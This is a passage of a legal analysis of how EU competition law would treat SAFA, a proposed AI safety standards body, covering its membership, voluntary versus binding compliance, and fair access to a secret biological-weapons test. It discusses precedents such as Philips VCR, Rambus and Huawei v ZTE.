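When the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it in July 2023, they opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that are more capable than the most advanced existing ones.

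These criteria are looser than those of IACS. A classification society could check whether it qualified by counting its inspectors, but a developer cannot measure whether its commitment to safety is strong enough. Existing members control the definition of a frontier model and can change it as models improve. The criteria also exclude auditors, makers of safety software and most smaller developers, all of whom a weapons test could affect.

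This matters little while the Forum publishes descriptions of good practice that companies can ignore. It would matter more if SAFA turned a Forum paper into a standard, because a closed group would have done the preparatory work. Footnote 323 refers to preparation within the standards body, so SAFA could argue that the Forum is a separate organisation. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum and are also planning SAFA, so a court might well look at the process as a whole.

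SAFA has no published membership rules. Its standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. But standards based on the laboratories' existing safety commitments may favour the founders even if membership is open, because the companies that wrote those commitments already work in ways that fit them. Other companies would have to adapt, so they need a chance to propose a different starting point.

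The founders seem to be looking for prominent outsiders to run the body. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), published on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that they have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. According to 李, others under discussion include the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR. Independent leaders might treat small companies more fairly than the founders would, but they would not by themselves satisfy paragraph 452, which gives competitors a right to take part on their own behalf.

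SAFA would probably not assess Meta and many open-model developers in the first round, but that does not settle whether it must let them take part. A company that SAFA does not assess can still have a strong interest in the criteria. Its next model may cross the threshold, and until then customers may prefer models that have passed. If SAFA admitted only companies whose models it assessed, larger competitors would have written the rules before newcomers could join. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this, especially for developers of open models.

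### Cohere's "cartel" charge

The best-known objection to the plan comes from a competitor, Cohere. In its post of 13 September 2026, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez calls the large laboratories a cartel. He objects that a few dominant companies would define safety standards for everyone and would also determine how fast the technology progresses. The first objection is largely about participation, and the second is about limiting output, which the safe harbour does not protect.

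Gomez supports the first complaint with the example of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three rating agencies and, he writes, never published criteria for recognising others. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. These agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison isn't exact, because a regulator created that barrier and no public authority would supervise SAFA. But it illustrates why IACS had to publish its criteria and give reasons for refusing an applicant.

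Cohere has commercial reasons to object, since it sells AI systems to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries and would lose business if they began requiring a test designed by its larger rivals. In The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), Gomez describes the issue as a small Silicon Valley group holding too much power. Neither the commercial interest nor this framing weakens the complaint legally. Excluded competitors are often the first to notice a breach of Article 101, and they can sue over it.

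The three laboratories do not appear to have answered Gomez directly. The closest thing to a reply is an argument Demis Hassabis had already made in July for an industry-funded body. The Straits Times reported him as saying that it would need substantial money to attract leading technical talent and pay for computing power. That is a good reason for large companies to fund most of the work, but not for them to control the committees, because a body can charge members according to their size and still give each of them one vote.

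Others doubt that the laboratories could run a cartel even if they wanted to. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in one and that technology executives are fiercely competitive. This is a fair point about a joint slowdown, which would fail if Meta carried on. It is weaker on standards, because three companies can write a test that harms a smaller rival without Meta's help if enough customers ask for it.

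Gomez's charge is premature as a legal claim because SAFA has not refused anyone. The founders could answer most of the complaint about participation by inviting Cohere to join on equal terms. Gomez also accuses the laboratories of asking to bend the competition rules, but under EU law they would need no special treatment to write an open, voluntary standard.

### Open-weight, European and Chinese developers

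Other developers could raise the same complaint, and the reasons for keeping them out differ.

Open-weight developers publish their trained models so anyone can download and run them. They compete with companies that sell access, because a customer who can run a good model for free may not want to pay for one. They also have an interest in how the weapons test works. A company that hosts its own model can put a filter in front of it, but a user who downloads a model can remove the filter. If the drafters all sell hosted models, they might write a test that only hosted safeguards can pass. They might equally be right that some open models are too dangerous to release. Open-weight developers need to take part in that discussion, even if the drafters decide against them.

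The large AI companies are not united on open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cohere and most of the biggest AI companies, though not Anthropic, signed a letter supporting such models, organised by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A standards body that includes several of those companies might be less hostile to open models than its critics expect, but outsiders have no legal basis for relying on that.

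European developers have the simplest case for admission. A company such as Mistral in France competes for the same EU customers as the three founders, so SAFA would fall outside the safe harbour if it restricted membership to American companies. Cohere may soon be in a similar position because it has a deal to acquire the German developer Aleph Alpha (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Open membership rules may not be enough if every meeting takes place in California during the European night. IACS's online forum and written comments would help small companies more than a formal right to attend.

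Chinese developers are harder to include. Several offer capable models in Europe, often for free download, and paragraph 452 refers to all competitors, whatever their nationality. A standards body that excluded every Chinese company would therefore fall outside the safe harbour. Its founders might reply that American law or caution prevents them from discussing biological weapons with companies that a foreign government can influence.

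That argument justifies withholding some information, but it doesn't justify excluding Chinese companies from the rest of the work. They could comment on the timetable, the cost of the test and the pass mark without learning anything dangerous. There is also some precedent for accommodating standards work in export rules. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its controls so that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies, after uncertainty had led some of them to hold back. If American law did forbid a particular disclosure, SAFA could rely on that law only for that disclosure. It would still have to assess how the resulting gap in participation affected competition in Europe.

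### When a closed group may do no harm

Under paragraph 467, keeping companies from influencing a standard is likely to restrict competition, but paragraph 470 gives three situations in which it may not. SAFA's founders would find it difficult to rely on any of the three.

**Several standards compete.** If customers accept any of several weapons tests, a company that cannot influence one can use or help to write another. Among rival bodies, MLCommons already grades chatbots on how they respond to dangerous requests, and the formal standards bodies are working on AI too. But a buyer who wants a six-week test of whether a model helps people to make pathogens will not accept a general safety grade instead. Two bodies controlled by the same five developers would also probably not compete very hard. SAFA's founders want common rules for the whole frontier industry, so the more they succeed, the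 less they can argue that standards compete.

**Openness would have prevented the standard.** This applies when the body could not have adopted the standard, or would have been unlikely to, without restricting who took part. The founders have some evidence for this, since opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia may have stalled the earlier plan for federal oversight. A company that dislikes a test can also delay it by joining the committee and objecting repeatedly.

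Yet Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House accord only days after the reports about SAFA, so they were willing to agree to something. The accord is vague, and agreeing on a pass mark would be much harder, but majority voting would stop any one company from blocking a test. If the founders feared that a majority would choose a weaker test, they would be objecting to the result of open participation, and paragraph 470 probably does not cover that objection. They would have a stronger case if they showed that they had tried an open process, or explained in detail why a larger group could not have finished the work.

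The most promising argument for SAFA is that the closure is temporary, but this depends on all competitors being able to get involved at major milestones. Somebody has to hold the first meeting, and three companies can draft a constitution faster than thirty. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the founders were already holding talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

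The argument weakens as the decisions become more important. For the weapons test, the major milestones would include choosing the scope and the method, setting the pass mark and adopting the final text. A competitor that first sees the test after the founders have chosen the method has missed two of them. The founders could protect themselves by announcing when the closed phase will end and treating everything they write before then as a proposal that a wider membership can reject.

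Paragraph 469 makes all three arguments harder to use for important standards. Equal access becomes more important as a standard's likely impact and range of possible uses grow. General-purpose models have an unusually wide range of uses, so a test that governed their release would affect many industries.

### Informing and consulting outsiders

If a body keeps its membership closed, informing and consulting stakeholders about work in progress may remove or lessen the negative effects of restricted participation (paragraph 471). The Guidelines suggest procedures for collective representation, an addition that Norton Rose Fulbright also highlights. National delegations already play a similar role in CEN and CENELEC, the formal European standards bodies. In SAFA, smaller developers could elect two representatives to each drafting committee.

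Consultation must be able to change the result. If the five developers published a draft weapons test, waited a month and adopted it unchanged without explanation, smaller companies would have seen the draft but had no influence on it. IACS's chairs had to record every participant's views in their recommendations. An AI body could go further and answer each substantial objection in writing. This would take little work, and the answers would be useful evidence if a rejected competitor later claimed that nobody had listened.

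Collective representation also has limits, because small developers compete with each other and may disagree. An open-weight developer in Paris and a company that sells hosted models in Toronto could want opposite things from the weapons test, and one elected representative could not argue for both.

### Drafting a test that is dangerous to publish

Chapter 7 contains no exception for hazardous information, and IACS had to publish its background documents. Could the developers keep the 400 questions in the weapons test secret and still meet the first two conditions?

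A standards body could probably meet the transparency requirement while keeping hazardous test questions, such as those about anthrax, confidential. Paragraph 453 requires that stakeholders can inform themselves about the standardisation work, which need not mean that they can read every document. Outsiders can learn what the test will measure, when drafts are due and why the drafters rejected an alternative without seeing those questions.

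| Material | Who could see it during drafting |
|---|---|
| Scope, timetable, list of participants and votes | Everyone |
| Criteria for choosing questions, design of the volunteer trial, pass mark and reasons for it | Everyone |
| Sample questions about harmless organisms | Everyone |
| Detailed list of topics and trial results without hazardous detail | Any competitor that accepts confidentiality terms |
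| Questions, answers, laboratory tasks and marking scheme | Vetted individuals |

The marking scheme belongs in the last row because it shows which steps in making a weapon are hardest and how to get past them. Disclosing a model's average score is harmless, but a terrorist who saw which questions it answered correctly would know which model to use and what to ask it.

Developers have a second reason to keep the questions secret, because a model trained on published questions can pass without being safe. That reason applies equally to the drafters. In the example, specialists from the five companies help write the questions, so their employers could prepare for the test while a newcomer took it unseen. X/Open's members had a similar advantage in know-how. It would be fairer to let all competitors help decide the topics and method, and to have scientists who work for none of them write the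 questions.

Running such a test without revealing the questions is a technical problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a report of 27 August, *Double Blind Evals*, by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and colleagues. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to a model through its owner's systems, where the owner can read them. The owner could instead hand over the model's weights, but this almost never happens. The report sets out a way to keep both the questions and the weights secret, and describes a live run on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. If the method works for larger models, founders will find it harder to argue that they must see the questions.

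Participation is more difficult than transparency, because paragraph 452 gives competitors a role in the drafting. But a company takes part through individuals, and requiring them to pass a security check does not necessarily exclude the company. A system of vetted representatives would probably satisfy the first condition if every competitor could nominate someone, the founders' own staff went through the same checks, and small developers could afford to take part. There appears to be no decision on this point.

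The outcome could depend on how participants are vetted. American security clearance is generally open only to US citizens, so a body that required it would exclude most employees of European developers. It would be safer to accept equivalent checks by other governments, or to let an independent organisation assess each person's expertise, identity and links to weapons programmes. A competitor should not do the vetting, since it could find reasons to reject a rival's best scientist.

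Some companies would still have nobody who could pass. They might share an expert with other small developers, or ask an independent biologist to report whether the questions were fair without disclosing them. Either arrangement would be the kind of consultation that paragraph 471 recommends. But those companies would still have a more limited status than the rest, so the body would have to justify the restriction by its effects. It could argue that the excluded companies had a say in everything except a small amount of dangerous detail.

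The drafters could also abuse secrecy. The five developers could label a document hazardous when it was only embarrassing, for example because it showed that a rival's cheaper safeguard worked better than their own. Under IACS's commitments, outsiders could appeal to an independent board against a decision not to publish, which is a useful protection. A similar board for the weapons test would need at least one vetted biologist who could read the withheld document and decide how much of it the public could safely see.

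## Must developers stay free not to follow the standard?

Suppose the five developers write their weapons test openly and every competitor takes part. One of them then finishes a model, sees a rival about to launch and decides to skip the six weeks of testing. The agreement meets the third condition of the safe harbour only if the others left that company free to skip the test. This freedom does little harm with most technical standards, but with a safety standard, the company that uses it may be the one that most needed the test.

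### What the condition requires

Paragraph 451 of the Horizontal Guidelines rules out any "obligation to comply" with the standard. Paragraph 464 gives the European Commission's reason, which is that the risk to competition depends partly on whether members of a standards body remain free to develop other standards and to sell products that do not conform. If the agreement binds them to make only conforming products, the risk rises significantly, and in some circumstances the agreement could be a restriction by object.

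The main concern is innovation, because companies that must all use one standard have little reason to develop an alternative (paragraph 443). A developer might skip the weapons test because it is careless or because it has invented a better test. The third condition protects the developer in either case, since the standards body would otherwise decide which reason applied.

Under paragraph 464, standards for minor characteristics of a product are less worrying than comprehensive standards, especially if they involve no essential patents. The five developers could point out that their test covers a single property of a model and probably needs no patents. But a failed test could keep the whole model off the market, so a court might not consider that property minor.

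Companies that impose an obligation to follow the standard can still try to justify it under Article 101(3), but paragraph 483 makes this difficult. It describes restrictions that make a standard binding on the industry as "in principle not indispensable". The companies would have to prove that their case was an exception.

The Guidelines illustrate the condition with electronics manufacturers that have substantial market shares and agree on a standard for a successor to the DVD. The agreement is unlikely to restrict competition if the process is open and the manufacturers remain free to make other products, but it is likely to if they agree to make only products that follow the new standard, because that limits variety and innovation.

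### Philips and the video cassette recorder

The precedent behind paragraph 464 dates from the 1970s, when Philips sold a video system called VCR, whose cassettes did not work on Sony's machines. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 1977* (1978), Philips and six other manufacturers, including Grundig and Blaupunkt, agreed in 1975 to follow the same technical specifications and gave each other free licences for the patents needed to make their equipment compatible.

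They also promised to make and distribute only VCR recorders and cassettes. No member could switch to Sony's system or even sell it alongside Philips's. A member that left the group would lose its licences, while its former partners could keep using its patents for free. Other makers of VCR equipment could join, but that did not make the agreement lawful.

Philips argued that exclusivity was a fair return for the free licences, and that its system could become firmly established only if licensees could not switch to another. The Commission found a restriction by object. It considered the restriction particularly marked because Philips led the market and, together with Sony, made more than 70% of sales.

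The Commission also concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption. Compatibility required only that members follow the VCR specifications *when they made VCR equipment*, and Philips's separate licences to other manufacturers required nothing more. The members cancelled the agreement in September 1977 and asked the Commission to close the case. It issued a decision anyway to settle the legal point, but did not impose a fine.

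Developers could make the same distinction for the weapons test. They can require any company that advertises a pass to have run the test exactly as written. A rule that bars members from releasing models that haven't passed is much closer to the promise the Commission condemned.

The comparison has limits, though. The Commission objected that the VCR agreement had excluded "other, perhaps better, systems", whereas a good weapons test would exclude models because they were dangerous. Developers could also pass the test with any safeguard that worked, while Philips's partners had to adopt its whole system. These differences make a binding test less likely to be a restriction by object, but it would still fall outside the safe harbour, because paragraph 451 makes no exception for worthwhile obligations.

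### Degrees of pressure

Developers can feel pressure to run the test without any formal obligation, and the legal position depends on where that pressure comes from.

| Source of pressure | Position under Article 101 |
|---|---|
| The standards body recommends the test | Meets the third condition |
| One developer publicly pledges to run it | Article 101 does not apply if the developer decided alone |
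| The standards body expels members that do not run it | Fails the third condition |
| Developers promise each other not to release a model that has not passed | Fails the third condition and may be a restriction by object |
| Developers jointly press cloud providers or customers to refuse untested models | Likely restriction by object |
| Insurers or public buyers decide for themselves to demand the test | Meets the third condition, but open participation and access become more important |

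A recommendation can be very effective and still lawful. In another of the European Commission's examples, food manufacturers with 70% of national sales agree on recommended fat levels, and a publicity campaign makes it likely that the whole industry will adopt them. The Commission considers the agreement unlikely to restrict competition, even though the recommendation becomes a maximum in practice. The manufacturers still compete on price, taste and much else, and some may try to offer the least fat. Developers could also compete to do better than the weapons test requires.

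EU competition law can apply to a recommendation even if the association issuing it calls it non-binding. In *Verband der Sachversicherer* (1987), a German insurers' association had issued what it described as a non-binding recommendation to raise premiums. The Court of Justice treated the recommendation as a decision of an association of undertakings because it reflected the association's intention to coordinate its members' conduct.

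Moral commitments can cause the same problem. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the White House accord of September 2026 as both voluntary and morally binding. The EU prohibition on anticompetitive agreements can apply even to agreements that are not enforceable in court. In *ACF Chemiefarma* (1970), the Court of Justice applied it to a gentlemen's agreement between quinine producers. If five developers gave each other their word that they would always run the weapons test, a court could well find that they had an obligation to comply. The accord is safer because its terms are too vague to dictate what anyone releases.

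A developer acting alone has much more freedom. It can announce that it will test every model and make this promise enforceable by writing it into contracts with customers. Rivals may read the announcement and decide to do the same. The risk increases if the developer says it will test only if its competitors do, and they reply.

Expulsion is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the member loses. A standards body that withdraws its label from a model that has not passed is only keeping the label accurate. But an expelled developer also loses its vote on the next version of the test, so the body may fail the first condition as well as the third. The VCR agreement deterred members from leaving, which the Commission counted as an additional restriction. Cutting off a former member's access to shared evaluation software would deter members in a similar way.

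Developers who promise not to release a model until it passes are directly limiting what each of them can sell and when. This promise is the most likely of the measures aimed at members to be a restriction by object. Its narrow scope and safety purpose would help the developers' case, although the fact that it applies to most of the market would weaken it.

Pressure on other companies is even worse. In paragraph 446's example of a restriction by object, a manufacturers' association sets a standard and presses third parties not to market products that fail to meet it. Google sells cloud computing as well as AI models, so it could decide by itself not to host an untested model, subject to Article 102. But it could not safely agree with OpenAI and Anthropic to press other cloud providers to refuse untested models. Explaining the test to those providers and letting them decide should be fine.

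Buyers can make a voluntary standard almost unavoidable. If every large insurer demanded the weapons test before covering a developer, few developers could skip it. The developers' agreement would still contain no obligation to use the test, because each insurer would have made its own decision. If the insurers agreed among themselves to demand it, that agreement would need its own assessment under Article 101. EU procurement law generally requires public buyers that refer to a standard to accept equivalent solutions, which leaves some room for other tests. But once most of the industry uses a standard, a company without access to it may be unable to compete.

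### Does a voluntary standard defeat its own purpose?

A safety standard is supposed to restrain the least careful developer, but that developer is the most likely to ignore a voluntary one. In the example, a company that skips the test saves €2 million and reaches customers six weeks earlier. A more careful rival may accept the delay, but not if it expects to lose customers to a company that tests nothing. Both might prefer that both run the test, yet each has a reason to skip it. A binding promise to run it would solve the problem between them, but an agreement containing that promise would not meet the third condition.

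Developers are aware of this problem. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to prevent a "race to the bottom". *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (eNCA, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people become very scared at any suggestion that some in the industry might "not do the right thing". It also reports US Senator Bernie Sanders's conclusion that the world needs binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

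Recent experience partly supports the sceptics. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a declaration that ten AI companies signed in November 2026, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. A voluntary weapons test would be more precise, but developers could opt out just as easily.

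Defenders of voluntary standards reply that other forces can make companies comply. One is a label that lets customers see which models have passed and choose those, as they do with helmets. Labels work best when the buyer bears the risk. A bank that buys access to a model is unlikely to be the victim of a biological attack planned with that model's help, so it may not pay much extra for a safer one. Public procurement works better for such risks because governments have to protect everyone, including people who never use AI.

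Liability could also encourage testing, because a developer that had ignored a well-known test would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software, although victims would still have to link their injuries to a defect in the model. The threat of damages is weaker for a catastrophic attack, because the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

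Members could also agree to **publish whether they comply**. If each developer announced at release whether it had run the weapons test and the overall result, careful developers would no longer have to guess what their rivals were doing. This should be compatible with the third condition as long as developers remain free to report that they did not run the test, because the agreement would then require them only to report, not to comply. They should report only when a model is released, since advance notice of testing could reveal launch dates. The standards body should also describe an untested model as untested, not as unsafe.

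The most convincing reply is that **legislators can impose duties that competitors may not**. Voters can remove legislators, and laws can bind companies that refuse to join any standards body. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they approach standards, including industry best practices. A developer can therefore decline to adopt the weapons test, but if it includes the test in its framework, it has a legal duty to run it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world.

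The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The gaps are larger elsewhere. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development among the gaps in UK regulation. Open Magazine reported that the US administration was considering whether to turn its accord into law or regulation.

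The objection is therefore right that a voluntary test may fail where it matters most. But a binding promise among the five developers would not fix this, because although it could stop them from undercutting each other, companies outside it could still release whatever they liked. To stop those companies, the five would have to organise a boycott, which is even harder to defend than the promise. Only legislation can bind the whole industry, and if it comes too late, developers will have to argue that their own binding rule deserves an exemption.

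### The more lenient rule for sustainability

The European Commission already accepts binding private standards in another field, sustainability. Under paragraph 549 of the Guidelines, companies can bind themselves to a sustainability standard if they stay free to exceed it and place no direct or indirect obligation on outsiders. Several other conditions apply, including that the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together have no more than 20% of any affected market.

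It is unclear whether a weapons test could count as a sustainability standard. *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised horizontal guidelines*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the definition of sustainability as broad. The definition covers economic, environmental and social development, and the Commission's open-ended list of objectives includes resilient infrastructure and animal welfare. A weapons test also fits the Commission's concern about harms that buyers and sellers do not take into account. But the definition starts from the use of resources and the needs of future generations, and none of the listed objectives is about preventing the criminal misuse of a product.

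Developers could make an argument from the wording, but it is not clear enough to rely on without first asking the Commission, which has promised informal guidance on novel questions about sustainability agreements.

Even a favourable answer might not help the five developers much. They have 80% of the market, so they would need to show that the test did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Paying €2 million per model might be acceptable. But agreements that limit participants' output do not qualify as sustainability standards, and a promise to withhold models that fail looks a lot like such a limit.

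### SAFA's enforcement powers

As Stan notes, SAFA's enforcement powers were still undecided in September. FINRA, the body it is modelled on, can fine, suspend and expel brokers because US law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises FINRA. If SAFA gave itself similar powers by contract, it would be imposing a private obligation, and its standards would fall outside the safe harbour.

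李 describes the intended body as better able to get things done than the Frontier Model Forum. SAFA could achieve this without punishing developers or requiring anyone to follow its standards. It could check whether a developer had really run a test, withdraw a label the developer had not earned and publish the result.

The plan for SAFA to specify how laboratories carry out their existing commitments needs more care. If SAFA could penalise Anthropic for changing its safety policy, that policy would become a duty owed to competitors. SAFA could avoid this by publishing its interpretation and letting each laboratory state whether it agrees.

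### The example standard in two versions

In the voluntary version of the weapons test, each of the five developers decides separately for every model whether to run the test. A developer that claims a pass must have followed the method and must publish the overall result. This version meets the third condition, even if all five run the test every time. It would fail the condition if they had privately agreed never to skip the test, because a secret obligation counts as much as a written one.

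In the binding version, the five promise not to release any model in the EU until it has passed the test. The standards body can fine a member €10 million for breaking the promise and expel it for a second offence. This version fails the third condition. Customers who wanted an untested model could get one only from the companies that make the remaining 20% of sales, and a developer with a better test of its own would still have to wait six weeks for this one. The developers would first have to persuade a court that the promise was not a restriction by object, and then probably rely on Article 101(3).

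They could soften the rule by requiring members to run the test but letting them release a model that fails if they publish the result. Members would still have to follow the standard's method, so this version would also fall outside the safe harbour. But no developer could veto another's product, and customers could decide what to do with the result. This rule would be considerably easier to defend than a ban on release, and it would remove most of the advantage a member could gain by skipping the test.

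## What does access on fair terms mean for a safety standard?

A small developer in Lisbon wants to show customers that its model passes the weapons test. It can download a description of the method, but it also needs the 400 questions, the marking scheme and perhaps the grading software, which its competitors' standards body controls. The fourth condition of the safe harbour entitles the developer to "effective access" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The European Commission wrote the detailed access rules mainly for patents, and they fit secret test questions less well.

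### The specification and the rights needed to use it

Paragraph 465 of the Horizontal Guidelines divides the result of standard-setting into the specification, which explains how to comply, and any intellectual property that a company must use to comply. If some companies cannot get one or both of these, or can get them only on discriminatory or excessive terms, the agreement is likely to restrict competition. The agreement may do no harm if the standard faces effective competition from other standards or from products that follow no standard.

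A standards body can usually give access to a specification easily by putting it on a website. Under paragraph 454, the body's rules should ensure access, so an informal promise from the founders to help anyone who asks would not be enough.

Fair access is harder to secure when a standard involves patents. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can make a compliant product without using the invention. Paragraphs 455 to 457 describe the intellectual property policy that a standards body should adopt to prevent hold-up, where a patent owner exploits an industry that has already committed to the standard.

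The main element of access on fair terms is the commitment to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Before the standards body adopts the standard, each participant that wants its technology included must make an irrevocable written commitment to offer a licence on FRAND terms to everyone, including companies outside the body. A participant may exclude a particular technology from both the standard and the commitment if it does so early in the work. A participant that makes the commitment must also ensure that it binds anyone who later acquires the patent, because otherwise the participant could sell the patent to a company that had made no commitment.

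Participants should also disclose in good faith any patents that may be essential, so that the drafters can make an informed choice of technology. Participants don't have to certify that they hold no such patents. If a patent application is still unpublished, a participant need only declare that it probably has claims over a certain technology. If a standards body encourages disclosure without requiring it, whether companies will still get effective access must be assessed case by case (paragraph 466).

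A standards body with a royalty-free policy does not have to require patent disclosure. A royalty-free policy would be the simplest choice for the weapons test, because developers who want every competitor to test its models have little reason to charge for permission to use the test.

### Rambus and Huawei

The memory chip designer Rambus belonged to JEDEC, the American body that sets memory chip standards, from 1991 to 1996. According to the European Commission's *Case COMP/38.636* (2009), Rambus may have deliberately concealed patents and patent applications while adjusting the applications to cover the standards under discussion. It began asserting its patents in 2000. Chips that followed JEDEC's standards made up more than 96% of sales between 2004 and 2008, so manufacturers had to take a licence or go to court. The Commission provisionally concluded that JEDEC's members would probably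 have designed around the patents if they had known about them.

Rambus disagreed but offered commitments, and the Commission closed the case without finding an infringement. For five years, Rambus would charge nothing for the two standards that JEDEC adopted during its membership. For later chip standards it would charge at most 1.5% of the chip's price, down from the 3.5% in some of its existing contracts. The FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, had brought a similar complaint, but an American appeals court set aside the agency's ruling in 2008.

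The Commission also considered that a dominant company could commit this kind of abuse without breaking the standards body's precise rules. Weak disclosure rules at an AI standards body would therefore not necessarily protect a member that argued for a grading method while hiding its own patent application on it.

Huawei's dispute with ZTE concerned the next stage, when everyone knows about the patent but the parties cannot agree on a price. Both companies owned some of the more than 4,700 patents essential to the LTE standard for mobile phones. Huawei had made a FRAND commitment, and it asked a German court to stop ZTE from selling products that used one of Huawei's patents without payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-170/13 Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v ZTE Corp* (2015) sets out the steps that a dominant patent owner must take before it seeks such an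 order. The owner must tell the user which patent is at issue and how the user is infringing it. If the user is willing to take a licence, the owner must then make a specific written offer that includes the royalty and the method of calculating it. A user that rejects the offer must promptly make a FRAND counter-offer and may not use delaying tactics.

This balance depends on patents being public. ZTE could sell its phones first and argue about the royalty later, but the developer in Lisbon can't use test questions it has never seen. The owner of a secret test can exclude a rival without a court order by ignoring its requests for access. Hold-up may therefore be easier with secrets than with patents. The opposite problem, which the Commission calls "hold-out", occurs when a user keeps using the technology while delaying payment. This can hardly arise when the owner can withhold the questions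 until the user has paid.

### What AI developers would need instead of patents

| Subject of the standard | What a developer might lack | Why it cannot easily make its own |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons test | Private questions and marking scheme | A good score on other questions does not prove a pass |
| Filters for dangerous biology | Hazardous training data | Collecting it takes rare expertise and creates a new risk |
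| Automatic grading of answers | The classifier, a model that sorts answers into safe and unsafe | Another classifier may give different grades |
| Removing child abuse images from training data | Hash lists, which are digital fingerprints of known images | The law forbids it to collect the images |
| Tests that run for weeks on many chips | Computing power | It can buy computing power, but at a high price |

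Computing power is different because it is a cost of complying, like a wind tunnel for a carmaker, and nothing in chapter 7 requires a standards body to pay for it. The founders' position would be weaker if their test ran only on Google's cloud or used ten times more computing power than its purpose required.

The other inputs in the table are information. Footnote 312 to the Guidelines explains that "intellectual property rights" in chapter 7 refers in particular to patents, but it extends the same principles to other rights that give their holder "effective control over the use of the standard". Copyright can easily give that control. It protects the wording of the 400 questions and the code of the grading software. A rival may write its own questions on the same topics, but they would not count towards an official pass.

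It is unclear whether the footnote also covers trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects valuable secret information against theft and misuse, but its recitals state that it creates no exclusive right, so anyone who discovers the same information independently may use it. On a literal reading, a trade secret is therefore not an intellectual property right, and the footnote does not apply. However, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property covers undisclosed information, and the footnote addresses control over a standard, which secrecy can give as completely as a patent. The broader reading, which includes trade secrets, seems better, though no court appears to have decided the point.

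The kind of right that protects the official test questions may not matter much, because paragraph 465 separately requires access to the specification of how to comply. If a developer cannot find out whether its model passes without those questions, they are arguably part of the specification. Founders who refused access on the ground that the questions were a trade secret would be taking a considerable risk.

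A FRAND commitment for secret information would also need different wording. A patent licence only has to give permission, because the licensee can read the patent. Permission to use 400 secret questions is useless until someone provides the questions or runs them. The standards body's policy should therefore commit the owner to providing working access within a fixed time and to including later versions.

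### A test that loses its value once published

Publishing the questions would help terrorists and let developers train their models to pass. But if the five developers kept the questions to themselves, the Lisbon developer could not show that its model complies. It needs to understand what the test demands, check its own model during development, and prove the result to customers. Different forms of access help with each of these tasks.

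The body could **publish the method and hold back the official questions**. MLCommons does roughly this with its AILuminate benchmark, releasing 1,200 demonstration prompts for anyone to use and keeping the official test prompts private. A developer can practise on the published examples, and its score will be a reasonable guide to its official score if the examples closely resemble the hidden questions. But the developer still cannot prove by itself that it would pass the official test. For the weapons test, the examples would also have to be about harmless organisms, which would make them a poorer guide.

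Someone therefore has to administer the hidden questions. One option is **escrow**, in which an independent organisation holds them and tests each developer's model. No competitor sees the questions, and the Lisbon developer deals with an organisation that does not sell models. The organisation would need strong security, because a single leak would ruin the test for everyone. It would also have to stop developers from recording the questions, either by replacing them regularly or by hiding them with a method like that of Trask and colleagues.

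Another weakness of escrow is that a developer who receives only a score cannot work out what to fix. The organisation could report results by broad topic and let an independent expert review questions that the developer suspects are faulty.

The alternative is **supervised access**. A vetted employee of the Lisbon developer would visit a secure room, run the questions on the company's model and look at the answers, but take no copies away. This gives the developer the best understanding of why its model failed. However, it also means more people know the questions, and it does not help a company with no employee who could pass the vetting.

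Escrow seems the best basis for the weapons test, with published examples for practice and supervised access when a developer disputes a result. Paragraph 454 does not prescribe a method, but it requires access to be effective. A right to use a secure room in California with a nine-month waiting list would probably not qualify.

Equal treatment matters as much as the method. Suppose the founders could run the official questions and the volunteer trial as often as they liked, while outsiders got one attempt. Volunteers' results vary, so a borderline model might have a 30% chance of passing on any one attempt. A founder that made three independent attempts and reported the best would have about a 66% chance of passing (1 − 0.7³), even though its model would be no safer than the outsider's. The body should give every developer the same number of attempts and publish all the results, or allow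 no private runs.

### How to judge a fee

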